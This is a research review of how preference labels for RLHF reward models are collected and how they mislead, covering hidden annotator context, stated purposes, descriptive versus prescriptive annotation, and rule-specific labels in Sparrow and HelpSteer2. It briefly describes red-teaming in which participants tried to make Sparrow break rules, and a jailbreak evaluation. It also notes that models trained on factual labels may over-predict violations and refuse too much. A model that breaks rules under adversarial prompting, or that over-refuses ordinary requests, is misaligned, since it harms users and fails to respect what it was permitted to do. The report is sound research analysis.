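More comparisons do not help because, as Zhao and colleagues pointed out, different utilities can produce the same choices. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A is worth 0 to everybody. If response B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, it is better than A by 1 on average. If B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, it is worse by 1. Annotators split evenly between A and B in both cases. The example assumes that annotators never make mistakes, but allowing for random error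 does not solve the problem in general. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user whose chance of choosing an answer varies smoothly with its value, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related proof that pairwise choices can't reveal which hidden types of annotator exist, and that this requires rankings of at least three responses.

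Hidden context is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that preference learning ranks responses by average utility if hidden context shifts each response's value by an independent random amount from the same reasonably behaved distribution. An annotator's ordinary carelessness may roughly meet this condition. The difference between patients and students does not, because it changes the technical answer's value by 4 and the plain answer's by only 1. Average utility is also not always a better target than Borda count. Borda count gives little weight to extreme preferences, which hurts a minority with an urgent need but also stops a few fanatics from deciding the result.

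### Scoring with a distribution

If a dataset does not record the context, a reward model can at least estimate how much is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. In the simpler version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and it predicts that a beats b with probability

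Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some annotators love and others hate gets a large s, and more data will not shrink it, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of examples.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, which combines separate helpfulness and harmfulness comparisons. The harmfulness part consists mostly of provocative prompts, so a model could infer from the prompt which question the annotators had answered. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data using the other question. When GPT-3.5 was given the same question as the annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

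The method detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. When the researchers trained it on helpfulness labels alone, the prompts and responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the combined data.

They then tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. The distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers used each reply's average predicted score. But when they used a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of each reply's range of predicted scores, the better distributional model scored the harmful reply higher in 13.4% of pairs. Its accuracy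 on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

This is good evidence that losing track of the question can make a reward model less safe, though the researchers designed the mixture and an AI produced half of the labels. The method is a limited repair. For the stent question, it could show that the value of the technical answer varies widely, but not that medical students want it. Pitis and colleagues make this objection and prefer to state the context or infer it.

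### Datasets in which the context decides

Stating the purpose helps only if the reward model uses it. Most preference data can't show whether it does, because the same response would be preferred without a stated purpose. Pitis and colleagues therefore built datasets in which each prompt has two responses and two contexts, and each context favours a different response. A model that ignores the context will be right half the time.

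GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, wrote nearly everything:

1. The researchers took 42,000 varied prompts that had no single correct answer.
2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two reasonable criteria and two good responses, one to win under each criterion. The criteria had to concern different qualities and could not be simple opposites.
3. It checked its own proposals against five requirements, with a warning that most would fail.
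4. For each surviving criterion, it wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without mentioning it.
5. After another round of checks, 10,167 paired examples remained for training and 1,000 for testing.

One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under the first criterion, the better essay uses nutritional facts and history. Under the second, it considers the effect on the food industry. The scenarios describe a student in a nutrition class and a student entering a business competition. This report calls the criteria "stated criteria" and the scenarios "stated purposes". The researchers judged 100 examples of each kind without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. Agreement was high partly because they had designed the data to be easy to judge once the judge knew the context.

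They also used GPT-4 Turbo to help write five user profiles and to relabel the test prompts as each user would. The table shows how often four models picked the labelled response.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, a small reward model | 51% | 87% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, a general model used as a judge | 52% | 93% | 81% | 80% |
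| GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge | 50% | 90% | 75% | 74% |
| Mistral RM after training on the new data | 51% | 99% | 96% | 80% |

Criteria and scenarios share the same prompts and responses, so the untrained models' drop of 12 to 15 points from criteria to scenarios measures how hard it is to infer from a situation what matters in an answer. Training removed most of that drop, although the test examples came from the same process as the training examples. The profile column is less comparable because its labels are different and less reliable. When GPT-4 Turbo scored responses one at a time, it reproduced its own profile labels only 74% of the time.

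A single profile covers every prompt from the same person, and a developer can infer it from that person's choices. Without a profile, the trained model correctly predicted 53% of the simulated users' choices. With a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 earlier choices, it predicted 76%, close to the 80% it reached with the true profile.

These datasets contain no human preferences, so they show that models can use a context, but not that a context would help with real annotators' labels. A smaller test used 1,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 guessed a context from each prompt and its two responses, and the guess improved nine models' predictions of the vote by 1 to 8 percentage points. When GPT-4 could also see the vote, the trained model's accuracy rose from 77% to 91%, but a context written that way can reveal the vote. The contexts that developers could have obtained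 brought small gains.

### Newer models and context

Pitis and colleagues also found that models sometimes did not follow an explicit instruction. Llama 3 8B Instruct was told to give poor responses higher ratings, but it still picked the conventionally better response 87% of the time on one benchmark. Later models use context better, but they still don't do so reliably.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six reward models and AI judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on synthetic users. They drew each user's values from real answers to the World Values Survey and added style preferences, such as warm or concise. The best model chose the right response 42% of the time with no information about the user and about 75% with the user's full profile of some 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded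 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. The 25-point difference still suggests that a short, relevant purpose helps a model more than a complete description of the user. When one response matched the user's values, the other matched the user's preferred style, and the instructions prioritised neither, all six models favoured style.

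A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model understood the context. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that receive a user's earlier choices as examples. These raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% in one case. The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples to represent a user with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models had apparently relied on cues in the text of the examples, such as the topics a user asks about, and made little use of the user's preferences. Rewording the prompt didn't help, but a method that adjusts some of the model's weights to each user's choices improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives.

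A reward model can probably use a stated purpose, such as a sentence about a tenant beside her boiler, more easily than a list of labelled pairs recording past choices. Developers could still apply the same swap test to purposes. If they change the patient in a stated purpose to a student and the scores stay the same, the reward model is not using the purpose.

### When the stated purpose is wrong

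A stated purpose replaces many annotators' guesses with one guess by the developer. Suppose the developer tells every annotator that the person asking about stents is a patient, and stores only their choices. Agreement rises from 50% to 61%, which looks like an improvement. But annotators no longer consider the students, as some did when they guessed for themselves, and the fitted gap moves from +0.07 to +1, further from the true average of −0.5.

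The error bound has a simpler form when one context c is correct and the developer assumes another, ĉ:

|error| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

If the developer states that the asker is a student when she is a patient, even a model with perfect judgement in each context is wrong by |1 − (−4)| = 5. Annotators would agree 96% of the time, so the most consistent labels in the example would also be the most misleading. The developer needs evidence about the users to find the mistake.

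Storing the purpose with each label makes it easier to correct a wrong assumption about who is asking. "The plain answer is better for a patient" remains true even if most of the people asking are students, so the developer can change the assumed shares without collecting new labels. She would still need labels for students if she had never asked annotators about them. If she stores only the choices, the purpose she gave her annotators becomes hidden context too.

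## What question do annotators think they are answering?

An annotator can know exactly who wants an output and still be unsure whose judgement the developer is asking for. Suppose a user writes, "Write a toast for my boss's retirement party." Reply A teases the boss about his age, and reply B is warm and formal. If the annotator picks B, she could be answering any of three questions.

| The question as she understood it | What "B" means | When "B" is wrong |
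|---|---|---|
| Which toast do I like better? (her own taste) | She dislikes jokes about age | Only if she slipped, for example by clicking the wrong button |
| Which toast would this user want? (a prediction) | She expects the user to prefer the formal toast | If the user would have chosen A |
| Which toast fits the developer's rules? (applying a policy) | She thinks the rules discourage jokes about age | If the rules allow them |

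If the boss loves being teased and the user knows it, "B" is accurate as a report of the annotator's taste but wrong as a prediction. It may also be correct under a cautious policy. The reward model receives the same pair whichever question the annotator was answering, so that question becomes part of the hidden context.

Developers have asked annotators to judge responses in different ways. Bai and colleagues relied on crowdworkers' own intuitions, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer the user's intent, and Sparrow's annotators applied rules. Annotators may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that people change their answers when they believe they are training an AI, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it norms they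 want it to have.

### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset creators should choose between two approaches. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators give their own beliefs, while in *prescriptive* annotation they apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. If nobody chooses, the labels neither represent people's beliefs properly nor reflect one belief consistently. These approaches match the taste and policy readings, respectively. Predicting what a user wants fits neither very well, because the annotator sets her own view aside but has no guidelines to apply.

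To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
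| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The control group is the most informative, because its members were asked the policy question but not given the full policy. They agreed with each other no more than people who were asked for their feelings, and the posts that divided annotators did not differ systematically between the two groups. Annotators with little guidance apparently relied on their own views. So a developer who asks "Does this reply follow our policy?" with only a one-line definition may well be collecting annotators' personal preferences.

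The experiment is small and covers one topic, but the large gap in agreement shows that detailed guidelines can get people to apply the same standard. It doesn't show whether the standard is a good one, and somebody has to decide whose belief goes into it. Guidelines can also become very long. In 2021, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's. Descriptive annotation is difficult in a different way, because a fair survey of beliefs needs many people per item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected labels from 641 annotators but for only 15 examples.

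### Judging facts and judging violations

Even when a rule is written down, annotators' answers can depend on whether they are asked about the rule or about the facts. Suppose a library bans loud talking, and a visitor shouts for help because somebody has fainted. Anyone would say she is talking loudly, but many people would say she isn't breaking the rule. A developer who asked only the factual question and inferred violations from the answers would count her as a rule-breaker.

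*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, 2023) found that this substitution introduces a notable measurement error. People asked about the relevant facts gave different labels from people asked directly whether something broke a rule, and models trained on the two kinds of label gave significantly different judgements. The kind of label could affect a model's performance more than the size of the dataset could. Models trained on factual labels predicted too many violations, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*. This may be because, as the library example suggests, people allow for exceptions when they judge a violation but cannot when they report a fact.

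When annotators apply stated criteria, a factual question such as "Does the reply mention a weapon?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Does the reply break the rule about weapons?" But a "yes" to the factual question isn't a judgement that the reply broke the rule. A model trained as if it were may refuse too much.

### Ratings and rankings of the same replies

The format of a question can also change the answer, even when the guidance stays the same. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had some annotators score a small open model's replies one at a time, from 1 to 7, and others compare replies in pairs, with "equal" as an option. They told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement. They then converted the scores into preferences, so that a reply scored 5 beat one scored 4, and checked these against the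 direct comparisons on 500 pairs.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same reply | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite replies | 14.2% |

The two sets of labels disagreed on about 60% of pairs, which is less severe than it sounds because most of the mismatches involve a tie. Agreement is still poor, since the labels matched on 40.6% of pairs and two unrelated sets with the same mix of answers would have matched on about 33%.

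Annotators' explanations suggest that they paid attention to different things when comparing replies than when scoring them singly. In one case, the people comparing two replies liked the denser one and found the other dull. The people scoring replies singly marked the dense one down heavily, partly because they thought it had not followed the instructions.

Whether judges score replies or compare them can decide which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. Human judges then measured how often the picks beat a reference model. When the judges compared replies, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When the judges scored replies instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0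 points, respectively, so training on comparisons no longer had an advantage.

In the human study, 13 people gave the ratings and another 13 gave the rankings, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by having the same 33 graduate students do both tasks, at different times, on 720 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. Two students labelled each pair for "quality", a word the instructions deliberately left undefined.

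A student's preference in one format matched her own preference in the other 60% of the time. Two students who both made direct comparisons agreed 59% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.50 and 0.40, so a student's earlier answer predicted her preference slightly better than a classmate's did. Outright reversals were uncommon, at about 12%.

The students also disagreed about different items in each format. Only about a quarter of the pairs with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other. If the disagreement came from ambiguous items, the overlap should have been larger, though with two labels per item, strong disagreement is partly luck. Comparisons also didn't produce clearly better agreement than ratings, even though better agreement is the usual reason for preferring them.

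No student in this study repeated a task in the same format, so some of the 40% mismatch may come from students changing their minds rather than from the change in the question.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried language models of up to 8 billion parameters as annotators, inferring each model's preferences from the probability it assigned to each reply. Measured this way, the models mostly agreed with one another more than the students did, but they disagreed on almost entirely different items. Disagreement between AI judges, at least small ones, is therefore a poor way to find questions that people understand differently.

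### Annotators who contradict themselves

People sometimes answer a question without having an opinion about it. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that preference datasets contain them too (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). They distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, and artifacts such as misreading the task.

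Their most striking example comes from PRISM, where one annotator saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers call the greeting scores a non-attitude and the Kanye scores a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the annotator had in mind.

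The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. PRISM annotators also rated replies during conversations, so earlier parts of the conversation may explain some of the changes in score. The paper's estimates of how often PRISM annotators contradict themselves vary widely. The researchers classed 19.9% of 683 similar pairs as inconsistent in the main analysis, and 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check with the same cut-offs.

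The researchers then asked what would happen if developers removed inconsistent annotators. They used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100:

1. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each annotator and theme, the researchers measured how much her ratings varied and divided this by the variation in random sets of her ratings. A ratio well below 1 counted as consistent.
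3. They split the annotators at the median ratio.
4. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators from everyone, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half, and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful.

The main reported result is that removing the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. But the 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, with the consistent half rating prompts as more harmful. If the halves contributed equally, dropping one would move the overall average by about half as much. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, but some verdicts would probably change with any new panel of five.

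The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt, because two prompts about self-harm can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who rates the mild one 10 and the severe one 90 raises her inconsistency score, even though she may be carefully applying a single standard, while one who rates everything about self-harm 95 looks very consistent. This could help explain why "consistent" annotators gave higher ratings. Removing the less consistent half might remove people who make finer distinctions along with those who click carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this filtering improves a reward model.

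A more direct test in the same paper compared prompts that made the same request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person rated one request for help sabotaging a reactor 100 and the other 0. Three pairs are very few, and only one researcher judged them equivalent. The average rating for the reactor pair also fell by 15 points between the two wordings, so many annotators may have seen a real difference.

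The evidence supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Some annotators give unstable answers, especially where the content gives them little to judge, but the size of the problem in ordinary preference data is unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that measuring it by repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would cost only another $250.

However, repeating items can't show whether annotators have misunderstood the question. The researchers note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could pass every consistency test by giving the same answer every time. To detect this, the developer would have to interview the annotators or analyse whether groups of them respond differently to particular items.

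### Teaching people to choose as the algorithm assumes

A developer could train annotators to answer the question the algorithm assumes, instead of working out which question they answered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in a simple video game, where a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values and then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

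Suppose one clip shows the vehicle collecting a coin while driving away from the destination, and the other shows it driving straight towards the destination without arriving. The first clip has the higher *partial return*, which is the sum of the points earned within the clip. The second has the lower *regret*, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Both could go into the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model:

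P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(return₁ − return₂), or

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

Most RLHF work assumes partial return. If people actually judge by regret, the algorithm will draw the wrong conclusions from their choices.

The researchers tried three ways of bringing choices closer to a chosen formula. One was to show participants the return or regret of each clip, which worked for both formulas with about 40 people per group. This was only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate those numbers wouldn't need the feedback. Another was to train people to work out the quantity themselves, which also worked for both formulas, with ten people per group. When participants moved to a new game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate.

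The simplest method was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect on how closely choices followed regret. In a version of the game with random events, neither new wording significantly moved people towards its intended formula, and one moved them towards a different formula. With nine or ten people per group, these results show that wording can matter, but they don't show that a developer can predict its effect.

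Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their method changes how people express their values, not the values themselves, in reply to the objection that it shapes preferences instead of measuring them. This is a good answer in the game, because the researchers had set the point values and could check what an algorithm learned against them. In most of the experiments, the influenced choices led the algorithm to play near-optimally more often than the control group's choices did. The clearest exception was training people in partial return, which made the learned behaviour worse even though people followed the formula more closely.

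The reply is much weaker for a question like whether an AI should joke about somebody's age. Nobody has assigned points to the possible toasts, and if people construct their preferences while answering, the training may help create the preference it is supposed to reveal. Leaving annotators untrained doesn't avoid the problem, because "Which do you prefer?" is also a choice of wording. Trained annotators are a reasonable way to apply a policy or a known scoring rule, but it would be misleading for a developer to present their choices as evidence of what the public wants.

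The direct application to chatbots is also limited for now. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language-model training treats a reply as a single step, where the difference between the formulas largely disappears. The difference could matter for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

### When disagreement is error and when it is information

If two annotators disagree about the toasts, the right response depends on which question the developer meant to ask. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive annotation as a problem to fix, since either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. A majority vote can remove occasional mistakes, but it can't fix an unclear rule.

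When a developer wants to record people's own tastes, disagreement between two annotators is part of the data, and a majority vote discards it. But an annotator who rejects a joke about age may sincerely dislike such jokes or may have clicked carelessly, and the label is the same either way. Asking both annotators again after a delay would help distinguish taste from carelessness. If each gives the same answer, carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, though they may still have understood the question differently.

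Each prediction is in principle right or wrong, because it can be checked against the user's own choice. Annotators may still disagree because the prompt leaves something out, as with the question about stents, rather than because they were careless.

The developer can also ask annotators to explain a sample of their labels. If two annotators label a joke differently, and one writes "I'd hate that joke" while the other writes "her boss would probably laugh", their labels may differ only because they answered different questions. The developer should then rewrite the question before collecting more answers.

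## Does asking about one criterion at a time give cleaner labels?

An annotator who compares the two boiler replies overall has to weigh everything about them at once. If the developer mainly wants to know which reply is more complete, the annotator's choice may instead reflect differences in length, clarity or tone. The developer could instead ask only about completeness.

### How other qualities hide the one of interest

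Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, put this argument into a formula. They treat an overall judgement as a weighted sum of the gaps between two outputs on each criterion, which they split into two parts:

overall gap = α_m Δ_m + Z_m

Here Δ_m is the gap on the criterion of interest, α_m is the weight of that criterion in the overall judgement, and Z_m is the weighted sum of all the other gaps. The weights add up to 1. With the Bradley-Terry model, the two questions then give different probabilities:

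P(A preferred on criterion m) = σ(βΔ_m)

P(A preferred overall) = σ(β(α_m Δ_m + Z_m))

where β is how consistently the judge responds to a gap of a given size. The table applies this to the boiler replies, with invented gaps, four equally weighted qualities and β = 1.

| Quality | A's lead over B | Contribution to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +2 | +0.50 |
| Brevity | −3 | −0.75 |
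| Clarity | −2 | −0.50 |
| Tone | +1 | +0.25 |
| Total | | −0.50 |

If asked only about completeness, 88% of annotators would pick A, but only 38% would pick it if asked which reply is better. The overall label would therefore usually favor B, the less complete reply. If B led by 1 on brevity instead of 3, the gaps on the other criteria would cancel A's lead on completeness, and annotators would split evenly on which reply is better.

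The formula also shows how much each answer reveals about the gap in completeness. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for a two-way choice is the square of the rate at which the probability p changes with the gap, divided by p(1 − p). It equals β²p(1 − p) for the direct question and α_m²β²p(1 − p) for the overall one, each with its own p. In the example, the overall comparison carries about 14% as much information about completeness as the direct question, so a developer would need about seven overall comparisons to match one direct answer. When both questions are close calls, the ratio is α_m², or one sixteenth here. Motwani and colleagues point out that these ratios overstate the information in the overall comparison, because the calculation treats the other gaps as known.

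But this calculation is for one chosen quality. Narrow questions give no advantage to a developer who wants to estimate the overall gap, if people answer both kinds of question equally consistently. Suppose she knows the weights and every question is a close call. One answer on each of K equally weighted criteria gives an estimate of the overall gap with variance 4/(Kβ²), the same as K overall comparisons. Narrow questions would do better only if people answered them more consistently, which would mean a higher β. The formula assumes the same β for both, so only an experiment can show whether people do.

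### Sparrow's test of specific rules

The most direct experiment with human annotators dates from 2022. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for DeepMind's Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". They kept each rule short enough for an annotator to understand without reading the others. They then compared the harm rules with a single general one, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful":

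1. Participants held 1,078 conversations with an early version of the model and tried to make it misbehave. In 538 of them, the participant aimed at one specific rule. In the other 540, the participant aimed at the general rule, with the specific rules listed as examples.
2. Raters judged all the conversations again, this time against every rule including the general one. Two raters independently judged each rule, and nobody judged more than five rules per conversation.
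3. The researchers dropped "unsure" answers and merged the specific ratings into one label: did the model break any specific harm rule? This gave them two labels for the same conversations.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 (95% CI 0.47–0.59) for the merged label and 0.37 (95% CI 0.29–0.46) for the general rule. Raters' disagreement was therefore 47% of the level expected by chance for the merged label, compared with 63% for the general rule. The confidence intervals don't overlap, but the gap between them is only 0.01.

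This is good evidence that people apply specific harm rules more consistently than a broad one, although even the higher agreement, 0.53, is only moderate. Some of the difference may have another cause, because the merged label combines answers to many questions about each conversation, while the general label comes from one. Asking more questions could have raised agreement by giving raters several chances to notice the same problem, or lowered it, since one mistaken "yes" changes the merged label. The general rule also covers harms that no specific rule mentions, and those may be the hardest to judge.

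Participants who aimed at one specific rule were also more likely to get the model to break it than those who aimed at harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which participants with the general rule seldom thought of, even though it was on their list. For a developer who needs examples of a rare failure, this may matter more than agreement.

Glaese and colleagues then trained two classifiers to detect whether the model had broken any rule. One took a conversation and a single rule as input and estimated the chance that the model had broken that rule. The researchers used its highest estimate across all the rules as the overall verdict. The other took only the conversation and gave a single estimate. The researchers compared the classifiers by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a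 randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

| Training data | Classifier that reads the rule | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that was given the rules did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it. But both were trained on the same rule-specific labels, and the researchers left out the general-harm ratings. The result shows that a developer should keep the rule attached to each label, but it doesn't show that labels collected under a general rule would have been worse. The classifiers also differed in design, since the first used the language model's ability to process instructions, while the general one added a new final layer that had to learn what counts as a violation from fewer than 400 conversations.

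### Harms that no rule covers

A list of specific rules covers only the harms its writers foresaw. Of the conversations aimed at the general rule, at least 19 exposed harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving dangerous information or misinformation. Glaese and colleagues give the total as 566 in one place and 540 in another, but the rate is about 3.5% either way. They suggest using a general rule to discover new specific ones. Raters who judge one conversation at a time would miss some problems with either kind of question, because those problems appear only across many replies. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet training roughly doubled its average bias score on ambiguous questions about social groups, from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

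Sparrow's training combined rule judgements with general preferences, which annotators gave by choosing the best of several replies with no criterion stated. In 8% of conversations, the finished model broke the rule that participants were trying to make it break.

Training on one criterion also risks lowering overall quality, even if the labels are accurate. Motwani and colleagues trained a small language model to write stories, rewarding a single criterion such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. AI judges supplied both the rewards and the evaluations, so this is not evidence about human labels. It does illustrate the danger of dropping Z_m from the reward, since the reward then doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at everything else.

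### Feedback on passages and features

Developers can also ask for feedback on parts of an answer instead of the whole. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark the problems within an answer and classify them, for example as irrelevant, false or incomplete. They trained separate reward models for the different kinds of problem and added the weighted scores. The resulting models did better than ones trained on overall preferences in both human and automatic evaluations, and changing the weights changed the models' behaviour. However, the annotators gave both the type and the location of each problem, and an overall preference gives neither, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of stated criteria from the benefit of more precise locations.

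Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, kept the overall comparison and added questions about individual features. In the main task, participants chose between mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. A mushroom's value was a weighted sum of its features. Some participants only picked the better mushroom. Others also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and a third group also described in words which features had mattered.

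The description is useful because it shows which features didn't matter. If somebody says that only colour and smell affected her choice between two mushrooms, the algorithm assumes she would make the same choice if their weights were swapped. It adds that imaginary comparison to the data, along with every other combination of swaps among the unmentioned features. When only one of six features matters, a single answer can yield up to 31 extra comparisons.

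In simulations with perfect answers, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than ordinary choices did, and its advantage was largest when few features mattered. A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, showed the same pattern. Participants who had to compare every feature found the task harder and took longer than those who only chose a mushroom. Participants who chose a mushroom and also described what mattered did not differ significantly in difficulty or time from those who only chose, but groups of 12 are too small to rule out a real difference.

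These results provide little evidence about whether people can report their own reasons. The researchers taught participants a formula for calculating each mushroom's value, so the participants knew which features mattered. The researchers also designed each mushroom's value to be the sum of its features' values. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having a preference about bounciness or colour. They also acknowledge that text is harder to work with than mushrooms, because nobody can easily swap the toxicity of two replies without changing anything else.

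### Attribute ratings against overall preferences

Results for separate criteria are less favourable when the replies come from a real assistant. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of label for the same prompts and replies. Annotators first scored each reply on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better of the two replies to each prompt and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. In this report's terms, the helpfulness score and the preference are general ratings, while the other four scores use stated criteria.

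The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then preferences weighted by strength (best version) | 94.1 |

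Adding four criteria to the helpfulness score did not improve the results, and the best model combined two kinds of general rating. The gap between 92.4 and 93.0 is small enough to be chance. Still, if separate criteria gave a much cleaner signal about overall quality, this experiment should have shown an improvement. The result fits the calculation about overall gaps. RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better response, and labels on the components of quality don't automatically help a developer with that target. She also has to combine five scores into one, and poorly chosen weights can lose whatever information the extra labels add.

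The experiment doesn't cleanly test the general question, because every annotator scored both replies on correctness, coherence and the other criteria just before giving her preference. Scoring may have made her look more closely, so the stated criteria could have improved the general labels too. It may also explain why the two formats agreed so well. Differences in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with preferences, whereas Bansal and colleagues found frequent mismatches when different people scored and compared the replies.

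The agreement figures for this dataset should also be read with care. Wang and colleagues used a form of Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance agreement and gives more weight to large disagreements than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs with no clear winner. These increases came from discarding answers on which annotators disagreed, not from making the question clearer to them.

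### Asking annotators for their reasons

Written reasons are a compromise between a preference alone and a fixed list of criteria. The annotator still judges the whole reply but also writes down what decided her choice. In the boiler example, "B is shorter, but it leaves out the valve" records two of the differences between the replies as well as the choice, and the developer doesn't have to think of either difference in advance.

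Training a model to explain its judgments gave disappointing early results. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had justified their choices in writing, and Wang and colleagues trained a model to write such a justification before naming the better reply. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 examples, with free-form explanations, and that more structured explanations might work better.

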